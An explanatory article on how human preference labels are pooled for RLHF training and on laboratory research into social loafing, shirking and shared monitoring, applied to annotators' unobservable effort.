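# Social loafing and hidden shirking in pooled human feedback for model training

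## How human feedback is pooled, and what the company cannot see

In the training of AI language models, human feedback means people's judgments of a model's answers. Companies buy these judgments in bulk. Usually, a person sees one question and two answers and picks the better answer. A large group of people does this many thousands of times, and the company pools their choices and trains a model on them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train the first version of ChatGPT, works this way.

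The company can read every choice a person makes, but it cannot see how much thought went into it. It also cannot see much of any one person's influence on the finished model, because the model was trained on thousands of other people's choices too. Psychologists have studied how hard people work when only a group's total counts, and economists have studied what happens when a buyer cannot observe the effort it pays for. Both problems arise here, but each differs somewhat from the textbook version.

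### One label, from prompt to reward model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A is three plain sentences: blot the stain, rinse it in cold water, and wash the jumper with a detergent made for wool. Answer B has eight friendly bullet points. It covers dried stains and when to go to a dry cleaner, but one step is a rinse in hot water, which shrinks wool. An annotator, a person paid or asked to judge model outputs for training, reads both and picks A.

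Annotators may be asked how strongly they prefer one answer to the other. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales that don't allow ties. But reward model training usually keeps only which answer the annotator preferred. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes this preference label as (x, y₁, y₂, Z), where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and Z is 1 if the annotator chose the first answer and 0 if the second.

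Many developers buy labels from data vendors, who recruit the annotators and deliver the labels in weekly batches. Lambert describes a six-week contract worth about $500,000. The buyer expects to throw out a good part of the early batches for poor quality, and hopes that by the fourth or fifth week the data will visibly improve the model. The first sign of good or bad work therefore concerns a whole batch, to which many people contributed. The company merges the batches, often with labels from other sources, into one training set. The annotators whose labels end up in that set form the pool.

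From the merged labels the company trains a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the short answer about the jumper scores 1.2 and the long one scores 0.2, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Scores of 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same figure, because only the gap matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the pool as probable as possible. Each label for A widens the gap a little, and each label for B narrows it.

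One label has little effect in a large pool. If 1,000 annotators judged this pair and 730 chose A, the best-fitting reward gap would be ln(730/270), or 0.995. If one of the 730 had chosen B instead, the gap would be 0.990. Real pools spread their labels over many different pairs, and the reward model has to generalise from one to another, so this calculation is only an illustration, but real pools do dilute the effect of each label.

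In the last step, the company uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores higher. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labels, a method known as direct preference optimization. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats the two methods alike for most purposes, and the difference does not matter here because the labels go into one pool either way.

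### What people still label in 2026

Human comparisons used to be central to this kind of training. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change since OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which used a single pipeline of human demonstrations, a reward model and reinforcement learning. In the recipes of 2026, several developers train specialist models for subjects such as coding and then merge them into one. A program can do much of the grading in coding and mathematics. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's account of two of its open models, describes programming exercises graded without an annotator, in which the model earns a 1 if its code gets full credit on the tests and a 0 otherwise.

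Preference labels are still used where nobody can write such a test. Lambert's examples in *Lecture 8* are which of two poems is better and which tone is kinder. NVIDIA's recipe trains a chat specialist mainly by RLHF, on a mixture that includes newly collected preference data. When the company merged its specialists, this one guided 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists its data sources as HelpSteer3 (a dataset of human-annotated preferences), a selection of visitors' votes on the model-comparison site Arena, and some machine-made safety examples. Anthropic still engages workers for "preference selection", according to its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. The company also has AI models produce preference rankings from its written principles, according to *Claude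 models explained*, a guide by the data vendor Toloka. Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

Cost gives companies a reason to use AI-made data instead of human labels. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts a human label at about $1.30 and a complete AI-made example, with both conversation and label, at one to two cents. The researchers trained three open models on each kind of data at equal cost. On general helpfulness, human labels became competitive only at $13,000, more than ten times the most the researchers spent on AI-made data, and even then they beat the best AI-made result for only two of the three models. On summaries, human labels never caught up. An AI judge scored the results, which may have affected them, though it agreed with two human checkers about as often as they agreed with each other.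 The researchers also did not filter out careless human labels. A company that pays a hundred times more for a human label has more reason to want the rater to actually judge the example.

Some of the paid work has moved from comparing answers to writing the standards machines use to grade them. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature about people who teach AI to do their old jobs, follows a writer it calls Katya through two projects for the data company Mercor. On one, several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. On the other, she rated chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions.

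### Shirking, loafing and the merged result

Judging the jumper answers properly might take two minutes, while clicking on one of them takes five seconds. If the company pays the same for either, it has a moral hazard problem, because the annotator makes the effort, the company benefits from it, and the company cannot observe it. Liu and colleagues model the annotator's payoff as the value of the pay minus the cost of the effort, which rises with care. Under flat pay, taking more care raises that cost without raising the pay, so an annotator who considered only money and ease would take no care. Many people do consider other things, and Liu and colleagues do not assume bad intentions. They list exhaustion and lack of expertise among the ordinary causes of poor labels.

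Shirking is choosing to give less effort than was agreed when the buyer cannot see the effort. Social loafing is working less hard when one's output is combined with others' than when it stands alone, whether or not one intends to. A translator working alone on a book can shirk by skipping the final check, but this isn't social loafing because nobody else's work is combined with the translator's. Careless labels alone are not evidence of social loafing either. One would have to show that similar people doing the same task took more care when their labels stood alone.

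Annotation only partly matches the classic loafing setting, in which several people work together, for example by pulling on one rope, and the experimenter measures only the total force. A labelling platform can log every label under an account and pay for it separately. Katya had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software before she could start. Her work was what psychologists call identifiable, meaning that someone could trace it to her.

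Evaluation potential is harder to achieve. It requires that someone can trace the work to a person and compare it with a standard, and many preference labels have no agreed standard. The company can see from a log that annotator 412 chose B, but a reasonable person might have chosen B too. Individual contributions are then pooled when the labels go into training. Liu and colleagues note that the trained model reflects a mixture of many annotators' labels, often with AI-generated data as well, and that developers measure it on dozens of scales. They conclude that it is nearly impossible to work back from the model's performance to how careful one annotator was.

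The annotator may well sense this. Someone who is one of several hundred on a project can easily come to believe that the result will be much the same without their effort, a belief known as dispensability. Katya's managers would not tell her whose model she was training, and referred only to "the client". Merging labels tends to reduce effort, while logging each one under a name tends to increase it, so whether annotators try less under these conditions is an empirical question.

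### A simple model of effort

To reason about care that nobody can see, it helps to have a number for it. Liu and colleagues use the effort rate η (the Greek letter eta), the share of items that an annotator judges with care, from 0 to 1. On a careful item the annotator chooses A with the probability p that the population's real preferences imply. On any other item the annotator flips a coin. Putting the two together gives

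P(annotator chooses A) = ηp + (1 − η)/2 = ½ + η(p − ½)

If p is 73% for the jumper question, an annotator with η = 1 chooses A 73% of the time, one with η = 0.6 about 64%, and one with η = 0 half the time. Lower effort moves every probability towards 50%, which shrinks the differences a reward model has to learn from. A single label for B is very weak evidence of low effort, since even fully careful annotators choose B 27% of the time.

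The model is deliberately crude. It gives each annotator the same η on every item, regardless of length, difficulty or time of day. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, also offer a version in which low effort shrinks the gap between the two scores before it enters the Bradley–Terry formula. At an effort of 0.6, the two versions hardly differ on the jumper item (64% against 65%), but they differ more on easy items. Where the gap is 4, careful annotators pick the better answer 98% of the time; the coin-flip version predicts 79% for the less careful annotator and the shrunken-gap version 92%. The shrunken-gap version seems closer to someone who skims, and the coin-flip version to someone who does not look at all.

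Neither version covers shortcut labelling, in which a person saves effort by choosing answers by an easy cue, such as length or position on the screen, instead of judging them. Lambert lists several cues known to bias preference data, including an answer's opening words, length and formatting. Careful readers may also prefer longer answers, so a preference for length does not prove shortcut labelling.

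Shortcuts still differ greatly from coin flips. If the annotator with η = 0.6 picks the longer answer whenever they are not paying attention, they choose A on 73% of careful items and never on the rest, which makes 44% overall. B, the longer answer with the hot water, is now the favourite. A shared shortcut can therefore reverse a majority, whereas coin flips can only shrink it, and adding annotators doesn't help if everyone's shortcut favours the same answer.

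### Other reasons to choose B

A labeller who picks B by flipping a coin leaves the same record as one who picks it for its length as a shortcut. Several people whose effort is not the problem also leave that same record.

Honest disagreement is the most common worry. Two annotators may both notice the hot water, but one rejects B because of it, while the other assumes anyone who owns a wool jumper would know better and likes the advice on dried stains. *Human or Synthetic?* reports that when two of its researchers separately judged the same 50 pairs for each task, they agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs and only 60% of the summaries. They are unlikely to have shirked on their own paper. Careful annotators could easily agree this rarely. If every item had p = 73%, two of them would agree on 61% of items, not far above the 50% expected from random choices. A company that treats disagreement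 as slacking will therefore punish many people who did the work carefully.

Lack of skill can produce labels that look as bad as those from lack of effort. An annotator may read every word of both answers but not know that hot water shrinks wool, and so choose B because it is more thorough. This annotator is already making full effort (η = 1), so a bonus for trying harder would not help. Adding a line about wool to the instructions would.

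Some annotators have no settled opinion. They see merits in both answers and would choose differently a few days later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbots should use what they remember about a person, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The questions came from the participants' own chat histories, so indifference to the subject probably doesn't explain the changes. But on a forced choice between two answers, a person with perfectly stable tastes who judged the same 36% of items carefully each time and flipped a coin for the rest would also repeat 68% of their choices on average, so the repeat rate alone is not enough to distinguish an undecided annotator from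 a careless one.

Unlike shirking, deliberate sabotage takes effort. A saboteur has to read both answers, see that A is better and then choose B, perhaps to spite the company or to make the model favour a cause. Liu and colleagues distinguish their own annotators, who give random labels to save effort, from those in a 2024 model by Hao and Duan, who misreport their preferences to sway the combined result. Over many items, a saboteur who always reverses an honest judgment would choose answers like A only 27% of the time. Random labelling alone never pushes the expected share below half, but a shortcut such as choosing the longer answer can do so when the longer answer is worse, so even a run of plainly bad choices does not prove malice.

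## Laboratory experiments on effort in groups

Psychologists have compared people's effort alone and in groups many times since the 1970s, mostly with tasks on which effort is easy to measure, such as pulling a rope, shouting, or listing uses for a knife. None of these tasks is much like judging a chatbot's answers, but the experimenters control what each participant believes about the group, so they can isolate the effect of pooling, which a company's ordinary records rarely allow.

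### Pulling a rope with imaginary partners

Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, gathered the oldest figures on effort in groups in the 1880s. Psychologists long knew them only through a short summary that Walther Moede published in German in 1927, and some mistook Ringelmann for a German psychologist. Kravitz and Martin (1986), in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, went back to the original report of 1913. Ringelmann had mainly wanted to compare ways of pushing and pulling a load, and comparing individuals with groups was a side interest.

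In Moede's summary of Ringelmann's experiments, people pulling alone on a rope averaged 63 kg of force. Three people together pulled 160 kg, compared with the 189 kg expected from three solo pulls. Eight together pulled 248 kg, so each person averaged only 49% of the solo force. Ringelmann attributed the loss to coordination, because people in a group don't all pull at the same moment or in the same direction. He knew that motivation might matter too, but measuring the total force on a shared rope cannot separate the two causes.

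Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, found a way to separate lost effort from poor coordination. They first repeated Ringelmann's comparison with 102 male students in groups of six, on a wooden frame with angled footrests to stop anyone slipping. Output per person fell to 91% of the solo figure in pairs and 82% in threes, then hardly changed, reaching 78% in groups of six. Ringelmann's steeper decline to 49% may be partly due to cruder equipment.

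The second study tested one real participant at a time, alongside five of the experimenters' helpers. The participant stood at the front of the rope, blindfolded on the pretext that the study was about visual feedback. The helper behind him swayed the rope an inch or two and occasionally made sounds of exertion, but did not pull. The participant therefore always pulled alone while believing he had up to five partners, so poor coordination could not explain any drop in force. None of the 36 men whose results counted became suspicious. They pulled at about 90% of their solo force with one imaginary partner, 85% with two and 86% with five.

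Real groups of three lost 18 percentage points and imaginary ones lost 15, so nearly all of the loss at that size seems to have come from reduced effort. Real groups of six lost 22 points and imaginary ones lost 14, so about a third of the loss seems to have come from poor coordination. These estimates are rough because the two studies used slightly different procedures.

The second study also has a rival explanation. Between turns, participants took off the blindfold and watched the helpers pull, so they knew that anyone who wasn't pulling would be watching. A man pulling alone had an audience of five, while a man pulling with five others was watched only by the experimenters. The difference in effort may have come more from participants showing off when they pulled alone than from slacking when they pulled in a group.

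### Shouting in a headset

Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, named social loafing and dealt with the audience problem. Their first experiment used eight groups of six male undergraduates, who sat in a semicircle and clapped or cheered as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time. Each group did 36 rounds of clapping and 36 of cheering. In each set, every person performed twice alone, four times in a pair, four times in a group of four and six times in the full group. A meter four metres away recorded the sound, which the researchers converted to pressure in dynes per square centimetre.

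Output per person was about 3.7 alone, 2.6 in pairs, 1.8 in groups of four and 1.5 in groups of six. The researchers calculated that pairs reached 71% of their members' combined capacity, groups of four 51% and groups of six 40%.

This drop may not reflect any loss of effort. Separate voices are out of step with each other, so the sound pressure from n equally loud, independent sources grows only with the square root of n. If everyone shouted as hard in company as alone, the pressure per person would fall to 1/√n of the solo figure, or 71% in pairs, 50% in fours and 41% in sixes. Latané and colleagues measured almost exactly these figures. They listed sound cancellation among the possible causes, along with people facing different ways and peaking at different moments, and designed a second experiment to exclude such losses.

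In a follow-up experiment, six new groups of six men wore blindfolds and headphones. A recording of six people shouting played at 90 decibels during every trial, so the men could not hear themselves or each other. On some trials, they actually shouted alone, in pairs or as a group of six. On others, one man heard through his headphones that he would shout with one other person or with the whole group, while the others heard that he would shout alone. The audience was the same size in every condition and could not see or hear whoever was shouting. Each man shouted 24 times over 75 trials.

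Men who knew they were alone averaged 9.22 dynes per square centimetre, about twice the solo figure in the first experiment. They shouted at 82% of that level (about 7.6) with one imaginary companion and at 74% (about 6.8) with five. Poor coordination can't explain this drop, since the companions were imaginary. Men in real pairs shouted at 66% of the solo level, and those in real groups of six at 36%. Latané and colleagues concluded that reduced effort caused roughly half of the loss in real groups. The share is a little over half for pairs and about two fifths for groups of six.

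The table gives output per person as a percentage of solo output in the rope studies and in the second shouting experiment.

| Group size | Rope, 1880s | Rope, 1974, real groups | Rope, 1974, imaginary partners | Shouting, 1979, real groups | Shouting, 1979, imaginary partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 91% | 90% | 66% | 82% |
| 3 | 85% | 82% | 85% | – | – |
| 6 | – | 78% | 86% | 36% | 74% |
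| 8 | 49% | – | – | – | – |

The two columns for imaginary partners are the best evidence here that people try less when they think others are contributing. The loss is modest, somewhere between a tenth and a quarter. Some of it may have arisen because the men shifted effort between trials. The same men shouted both alone and in company, and Latané and colleagues suggest that they may have saved their strength for the trials on which somebody could credit them with the result.

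These columns are a poor guide to effort in a large pool. For their imaginary groups, Latané and colleagues fitted a curve in which effort falls with group size n as n^−0.14. For a pool of 1,000 people, that curve would put effort at 38% of the solo level. In the rope study, the loss stopped growing after the second imaginary partner, which would suggest closer to 85%. Neither experiment went beyond six people, so there is little reason to trust either estimate.

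### Traceable work needs a standard

If people hold back because nobody can tell who did what, they should work harder when each person's output can be traced. Williams, Harkins and Latané tested this in two further shouting experiments in 1981. Shepperd's 1993 review of this research, *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, describes the first. Participants wore blindfolds and headsets and always shouted alone, but on some trials they believed they were shouting with one or five other people. As before, they shouted less when they believed they had company. The experimenters then gave each participant an individual microphone and explained that it would pick out that person's shouting on every trial. Participants then shouted equally loudly however many people they believed were shouting with them.

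The second experiment varied traceability between participants. Those who believed that the experimenters could always identify their output, even in a group, shouted hard throughout, while those who believed that it could never be identified, even when they shouted alone, held back throughout. The usual loafing pattern appeared only in participants who thought their output was traceable when they were alone but not when they were in a group. Because people who believed they were untraceable held back even when they thought they were shouting alone, a group isn't necessary for low effort. Groups reduce effort partly because they usually hide what each person did.

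Harkins and Jackson showed in 1985 that making each person's work identifiable is not enough to prevent loafing, so a platform that logs each label under an account may still have the problem. As Shepperd recounts, their participants listed as many uses as they could for an object. Half believed that the experimenters could identify their lists, and half that their ideas would be pooled anonymously. All of them actually had a knife, but within each half, some thought that everyone had the same object and others thought that everyone had a different one.

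Participants who listed uses for an object produced more ideas when they were identifiable than when they were anonymous, but only if they thought everyone had the same object. If the objects seemed to differ, there was no standard for judging a score, and identifiable participants produced no more than anonymous ones. Effort depended on whether a person's work could be evaluated, not just on whether it could be traced to them. A preference label that carries the annotator's name but has no agreed right answer resembles the condition with different objects, where identifiability did not increase effort.

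People can also work harder when only they will be able to evaluate their performance. In a 1987 study by Szymanski and Harkins, which Shepperd also describes, some participants expected to learn how many uses the previous term's students had thought of on average, which would let them judge their own performance. This expectation raised their output even when they believed that nobody else would know their score. A private benchmark can therefore motivate someone who cares about doing well. It may work less well for someone who has stopped caring, and volunteers in a psychology study probably include few such people.

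Most of these experiments counted ideas without grading their quality. Shepperd cites 1988 work by Bartis, Szymanski and Harkins in which evaluation raised the number of ideas but could make them less creative, perhaps because worrying about evaluation interferes with creativity. A company that makes annotators feel watched could similarly get more effort without better judgment.

### When one person's effort seems unnecessary

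Some people cut their effort even when everyone can see what they are doing. Kerr and Bruun (1983), in *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses*, produced this effect by changing how individual scores combined into a group score. The group received its best member's score on some tasks and its worst member's score on others. Participants blew air into a device and believed that they were either better or worse at this than the rest of the group.

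The first of the three experiments had 189 undergraduates in groups of two, four and eight. The supposedly able members tried harder when the best score counted, and the less able ones tried harder when the worst score counted, so people worked harder when the result seemed to depend on them. Group size had no effect, which Kerr and Bruun attributed to a flaw in the procedure. They fixed the flaw and ran a second experiment with 73 people, in which effort fell as group size increased. The experimenters could identify every member's output at every group size, so anonymity cannot explain the drop. Kerr and Bruun called this free riding and reserved "social loafing" for losses of effort caused by anonymity, though a broader definition of loafing covers both.

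Labelling projects can make people dispensable in a similar way. Suppose a company asks three annotators to judge each pair of answers and keeps the majority choice. One annotator's label changes the result only when the other two disagree. If each careful annotator has a 73% chance of choosing a particular answer, the other two will disagree on 39% of pairs. On easy pairs, where the chance is 98%, they will disagree on only 4%. An annotator who works this out has a fairly good reason not to read the easy pairs.

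Harkins and Petty found in 1982 that people work harder, even anonymously, when nobody else is doing their part of the job. In one of their experiments, as Shepperd describes it, participants watched for signals on a television screen divided into quarters. Some thought that three other people were watching the same quarter, and others thought that they were watching theirs alone. Participants put in less effort, as measured by errors, only when they were anonymous and believed they were duplicating others' work. This is one of the few early experiments to measure sustained attention instead of noise or number of ideas, so it resembles annotation more closely than most.

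In another experiment by Harkins and Petty, groups of nine listed uses for either a knife or a detached doorknob. Anonymity lowered output for the knife but not for the doorknob. They explained this by suggesting that people working on a hard problem don't expect others to come up with the same ideas. Alternatively, a doorknob may have so few uses that nobody had much room to do worse. Harkins and Petty argued against that reading, and Shepperd found their argument compelling.

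People's effort also depends on what they expect of their partners. In an experiment Kerr published in 1983, participants pumped air towards a target. Those with a capable, hard-working partner eased off and let the partner do the work. Those with a capable partner who was slacking also eased off, apparently because they didn't want to be exploited, which psychologists call the sucker effect. Participants kept up full effort when the slacker was in the same room but working on a separate score, so they weren't simply copying a lazy example.

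Williams and Karau found the opposite response, which they called social compensation, in three experiments in 1991. In the first, people who generally distrusted others listed more uses for a pair of scissors when working collectively than when working alone. In the second, while the experimenter was out of the room, a helper posing as another participant announced that he didn't plan to work hard. The real participants, who believed that the task measured intelligence, worked harder to make up for him. In the third, the helper claimed to be bad at this kind of task. Participants compensated when a serious experimenter had told them that the task was important, but not when the experimenter seemed unprofessional and said she was only making up an unfinished course.

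A slacking partner led people to do less in Kerr's experiment but more in Williams and Karau's second experiment. A likely reason is that the participants differed in how much they cared about the joint result. An annotator who suspects that colleagues are clicking at random might also work less or more, and may well give up if the project seems pointless.

### The average effect and the Collective Effort Model

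*Social Loafing*, a 1993 meta-analysis by Steven Karau and Kipling Williams, statistically combined the results of 78 studies. On average, people's effort was 0.44 standard deviations lower when they worked collectively than when they worked alone. If effort follows a bell curve, the average person working alone outdoes about 67% of people working in a group. This is a moderate effect, with a lot of overlap between the two conditions.

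Loafing varied widely between situations, depending especially on whether each person's work could be evaluated, how well people expected their co-workers to perform, how meaningful the task was, and culture. It was weaker among women than among men, and weaker in Eastern than in Western samples. The cultural difference is a reason not to apply the average, which comes largely from American students, to an international annotation workforce.

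Karau and Williams explained these results with what they called the Collective Effort Model. It belongs to a family of theories in which people work hard if they expect the work to lead to something they want. Shepperd and Taylor, in *Social Loafing and Expectancy-Value Theory*, set out the chain of beliefs it involves. For an annotator, it would run as follows:

1. If I read more carefully, my labels will be better.
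2. If my labels are better, the pool's labels will be better.
3. If the pool's labels are better, the project will succeed.
4. If the project succeeds, I will get something out of it.
5. What I get will be worth more to me than the effort costs.

Shepperd and Taylor express motivation as a product of expectancy (the first belief), instrumentality (the next three) and value (the last). A simplified version is

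motivation = E × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × V

where E is the strength of the first belief, I₁ to I₃ are the strengths of the next three, each from 0 to 1, and V is the value of the reward minus the cost of the effort. The factors multiply, so one weak link undermines all the others. Suppose an annotator is certain of every link except the second and puts that one at 0.01, because the pool has thousands of labels in it. A bonus for the success of the whole project would then lose 99% of its pull. Doubling the bonus would raise the product only from 0.01 to 0.02 of its original value. A reward for the annotator's own checked work does not depend on the three links in the middle, which is how the model accounts for the power of evaluation.

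The model is about people's beliefs, which may be wrong, and several motives can operate at once. Some people enjoy the task or feel a duty to do it properly, and their effort doesn't depend on what happens to the pooled work. This flexibility makes the model realistic but hard to refute, since almost any result can be attributed to a value that the experimenter failed to notice.

Shepperd and Taylor tested two of the links more directly. In their first experiment, 103 undergraduates sat in closed cubicles and listed uses for objects on slips of paper, as members of a group. Some heard that their group would win pizza vouchers or cinema passes if it finished in the top 10% of 40 groups. After each of four practice rounds, they received a false ranking. Some students saw their group placed close to the top 10% every time, at the 90th, 82nd, 92nd and 84th percentiles, while others saw theirs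 fall from the 86th percentile to the 49th. Students worked hard in the final round if they believed their own performance could make the difference for the group, even if they thought nobody could count their slips. The second experiment varied whether a good group performance would earn the reward, and people again worked hard when they saw a connection between the two.

Later researchers have paid more attention to when groups raise effort. In *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021) combined studies of effort gains and losses in a preregistered meta-analysis, with the plan fixed publicly in advance. They extended Shepperd's framework and the Collective Effort Model so that a single theory covers both. On this view, people may loaf in a group, but under some conditions they work harder.

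### From students in a laboratory to paid work at a screen

The experiments can still be useful for understanding annotators who work alone and never meet the rest of the pool, as many do. The men in the shouting study could neither see nor hear one another, and Shepperd and Taylor's students sat in separate cubicles. Their beliefs about the group changed their effort, and a person working at home can hold the same beliefs.

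A bigger problem is that most of these experiments used tasks unlike annotation. Participants had to produce as much force or noise, or as many ideas, as they could. An annotator giving a preference label has to make one good choice, and extra effort beyond a certain point may not improve it. Experiments in which groups judged something are closer to annotation, but there are fewer of them.

The participants were also mostly students, who often received course credit regardless of effort. They shouted for five seconds at a time or wrote for a quarter of an hour. Boredom over a six-week contract could make loafing much worse. But people who expect to keep working for the same company, unlike students in a single session, have a reputation to protect.

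The few studies with a stronger incentive suggest that loafing is fairly easy to remove when the group's result matters to its members. In 1989, Shepperd and Wright told some students they could skip a tedious memory task if their group did well enough. These students produced as many ideas as students working alone, although they thought their contributions were anonymous. Shepperd also describes a study of typing at a secretarial school, which is about as close as this early research comes to paid keyboard work. Students whose speed counted towards a total with random classmates typed more slowly than those working individually. Students grouped with three friends of their choice tended to type faster.

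Research outside the laboratory suggests the same. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues, in *In field settings group members (often) show effort gains*, argue that psychologists came to see loafing as nearly inevitable partly because they relied so heavily on laboratory experiments. Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues, in *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, reanalysed 302,576 swims in individual and relay races and found evidence that swimmers can try harder for a team. But relay swimmers are timed, have teammates nearby and are competing to win, conditions that may all be absent for an annotator on a large project.

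Pay is a further difference, and the experiments hardly address it. A student who shouted at half strength saved some effort but still had to sit through all 75 trials. An annotator on a fixed rate per label can hurry and move straight on to the next paid item, so low effort earns money as well as saving energy. The laboratory figures could therefore be too low for this kind of work. They could also be too high, because a company can dismiss an annotator it catches, whereas a student who held back still got the credit.

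## Experiments on shared judgment and checking

Psychologists have also tested whether people judge less carefully when they share the job with others. Participants rated texts and job descriptions, checked an automated system or searched images for faults. Several experiments found a clear loss of care, but two found none. In those two, people checked the same items without seeing each other's answers, much as independent annotators do.

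### Rating texts and job descriptions

In 1977, Petty, Harkins, Williams and Latané asked people to evaluate a poem and an editorial. Some believed they were the only evaluator, and others believed they were one of several. Shepperd lists this among the experiments in which people performed worse when they shared a task, even though poor coordination could not be the cause.

Petty, Harkins and Williams asked in 1980 whether people who share responsibility also become worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones. A careful reader should rate a well-argued text much higher than a badly argued one, while someone who skims may rate them about the same. They found that argument quality had less effect on the ratings of people who thought they shared the evaluation. Similarly, a lower effort rate η makes preference labels less reliable at distinguishing better responses from worse ones.

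In *Cognitive effort in additive task groups*, Weldon and Gargano (1985) studied how people reached their judgments. In their first experiment, 23 men rated a series of job descriptions, supposedly for a study of students' work preferences. Those who believed they shared responsibility rated fewer jobs and used simpler strategies than those who believed they were solely responsible. In the second, with 41 men and women, the sole judges used more of the available information, and a linear model predicted their ratings better.

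A linear model of this kind treats a rating as a weighted sum of the facts in the description. If each description gave the pay, the weekly hours and the travel time, the model for one judge would be

rating = b₀ + b₁ × pay + b₂ × hours + b₃ × travel time + error

The researcher finds the weights b₁ to b₃ that best reproduce that judge's ratings. Suppose two jobs are identical except that one is an hour further away. A judge who reads everything will probably rate the distant job lower, while a judge who looks only at pay will rate them the same. Over many jobs, the second judge's weights for hours and travel time will be near zero, so the researcher can identify the simpler strategy without asking the judge about it.

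How well the model fits is harder to interpret, because low effort can make ratings either more or less predictable. Someone who rated every job strictly by pay would make little effort but be perfectly predictable. Someone whose attention wandered would be less predictable, as would someone who rejected every distant job regardless of pay, since a weighted sum describes that rule badly. The people sharing responsibility used less information and were also less predictable, so they were probably not all applying one simple rule consistently.

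A company could fit a similar model to an annotator's choices, with answer length and screen position among the inputs. A large weight on position would be quite good evidence of shortcut labelling, and stronger evidence than a large weight on length, since nobody has a reason to prefer answers on the left.

Weldon and Gargano found in 1988 that people loafed less when they had to answer for their judgments. Interest in the work can also reduce loafing. Shepperd describes a 1985 study by Petty, Cacioppo and Kasmer in which people who generally enjoy hard thinking put as much effort into a pooled mental task as people working individually. In a 1986 study by Brickner, Harkins and Ostrom, students listed their thoughts about a proposed final exam. They listed fewer in pairs than alone, but pairs listed more when the exam might affect them than when it was planned for another school or for after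 they had graduated. An annotator may likewise have little personal stake in a stranger's question.

### Two people monitoring one automated system

Safety engineers often assign two people to the same check so that one will catch what the other misses. In 2007, Domeinski, Wagner, Schoebel and Manzey tested whether having a second person makes the first less careful. Participants monitored an automated process while doing other tasks. Some believed they were the only monitor, and others believed a crewmate was monitoring it too. The latter checked the automation less often and were more likely to miss its failures. But as Cymek, Jahn and Manzey point out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), people working alone did so well that the experiment could not show whether a pair would do better.

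Cymek and colleagues designed a harder version, in which 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They did mental arithmetic to order chemicals and opened valves to change coolant, while an automated system reported on 144 reaction chambers one after another. To check a report fully, they had to open two readings within a few seconds. Some participants worked alone. Others met a partner, who then sat behind a partition. They learned that only the pair's joint performance on the monitoring task would count.

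People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 reports on average, and those with a partner checked 85, or 25% fewer. People working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while those with partners checked slightly less. Between them, the two members of a pair checked an average of 125 different reports, which was not significantly more than one person checked alone.

If two people had each checked 112 reports independently, together they would have covered about 137. The pairs therefore got roughly half the expected benefit of a second person. Cymek and colleagues concluded that redundancy had not made the system more reliable, but an experiment with so few pairs could easily have missed a modest improvement.

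Expecting individual feedback seems to restore most of the care that people lose when they share monitoring. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, divided 46 people into three groups. Those who believed a crewmate was also monitoring the automation made fewer checks than those working alone and missed more of the unexpected failures. The drop was smaller in a third group, who also had a crewmate but expected the researchers to track each person's performance and tell them how they had done.

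Two later experiments in Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) had a similar result. People in pairs who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback did about as well as people working alone, so a second person was useful. However, feedback on monitoring can be based on right and wrong answers, which many preference labels lack.

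### Inspecting images that someone else also inspects

Hospitals often have two radiologists read the same breast X-ray. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, imitated this by having participants search 320 noisy images for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. The images were blurred except in a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each image they looked at and for how long.

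The first experiment, with 60 people, is probably the closest of these experiments to independent labelling. Some participants worked alone. The rest believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, knew their partner would not see their marks, and expected only the pair's combined result to count. These conditions should encourage loafing, but there was no clear sign of it. On average, people working alone found 3.6 of the nine targets in each quarter of the session, first inspectors found 4.5 and second inspectors found 4.1, but the differences were not statistically significant. All three groups spent about the same time on each image. Together, each pair found an average of 6.4 targets, slightly more than the 5.8 expected from two people working alone.

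In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that they thought their partner had made. The marks came from a script that marked every target for the first three quarters of the session and none in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was significant. That may be partly because first inspectors worked harder, knowing that someone would see their marks. In the last quarter, second inspectors found 3.1 targets and people working alone found 3.2, so there was little sign that second inspectors had stopped doing their own search.

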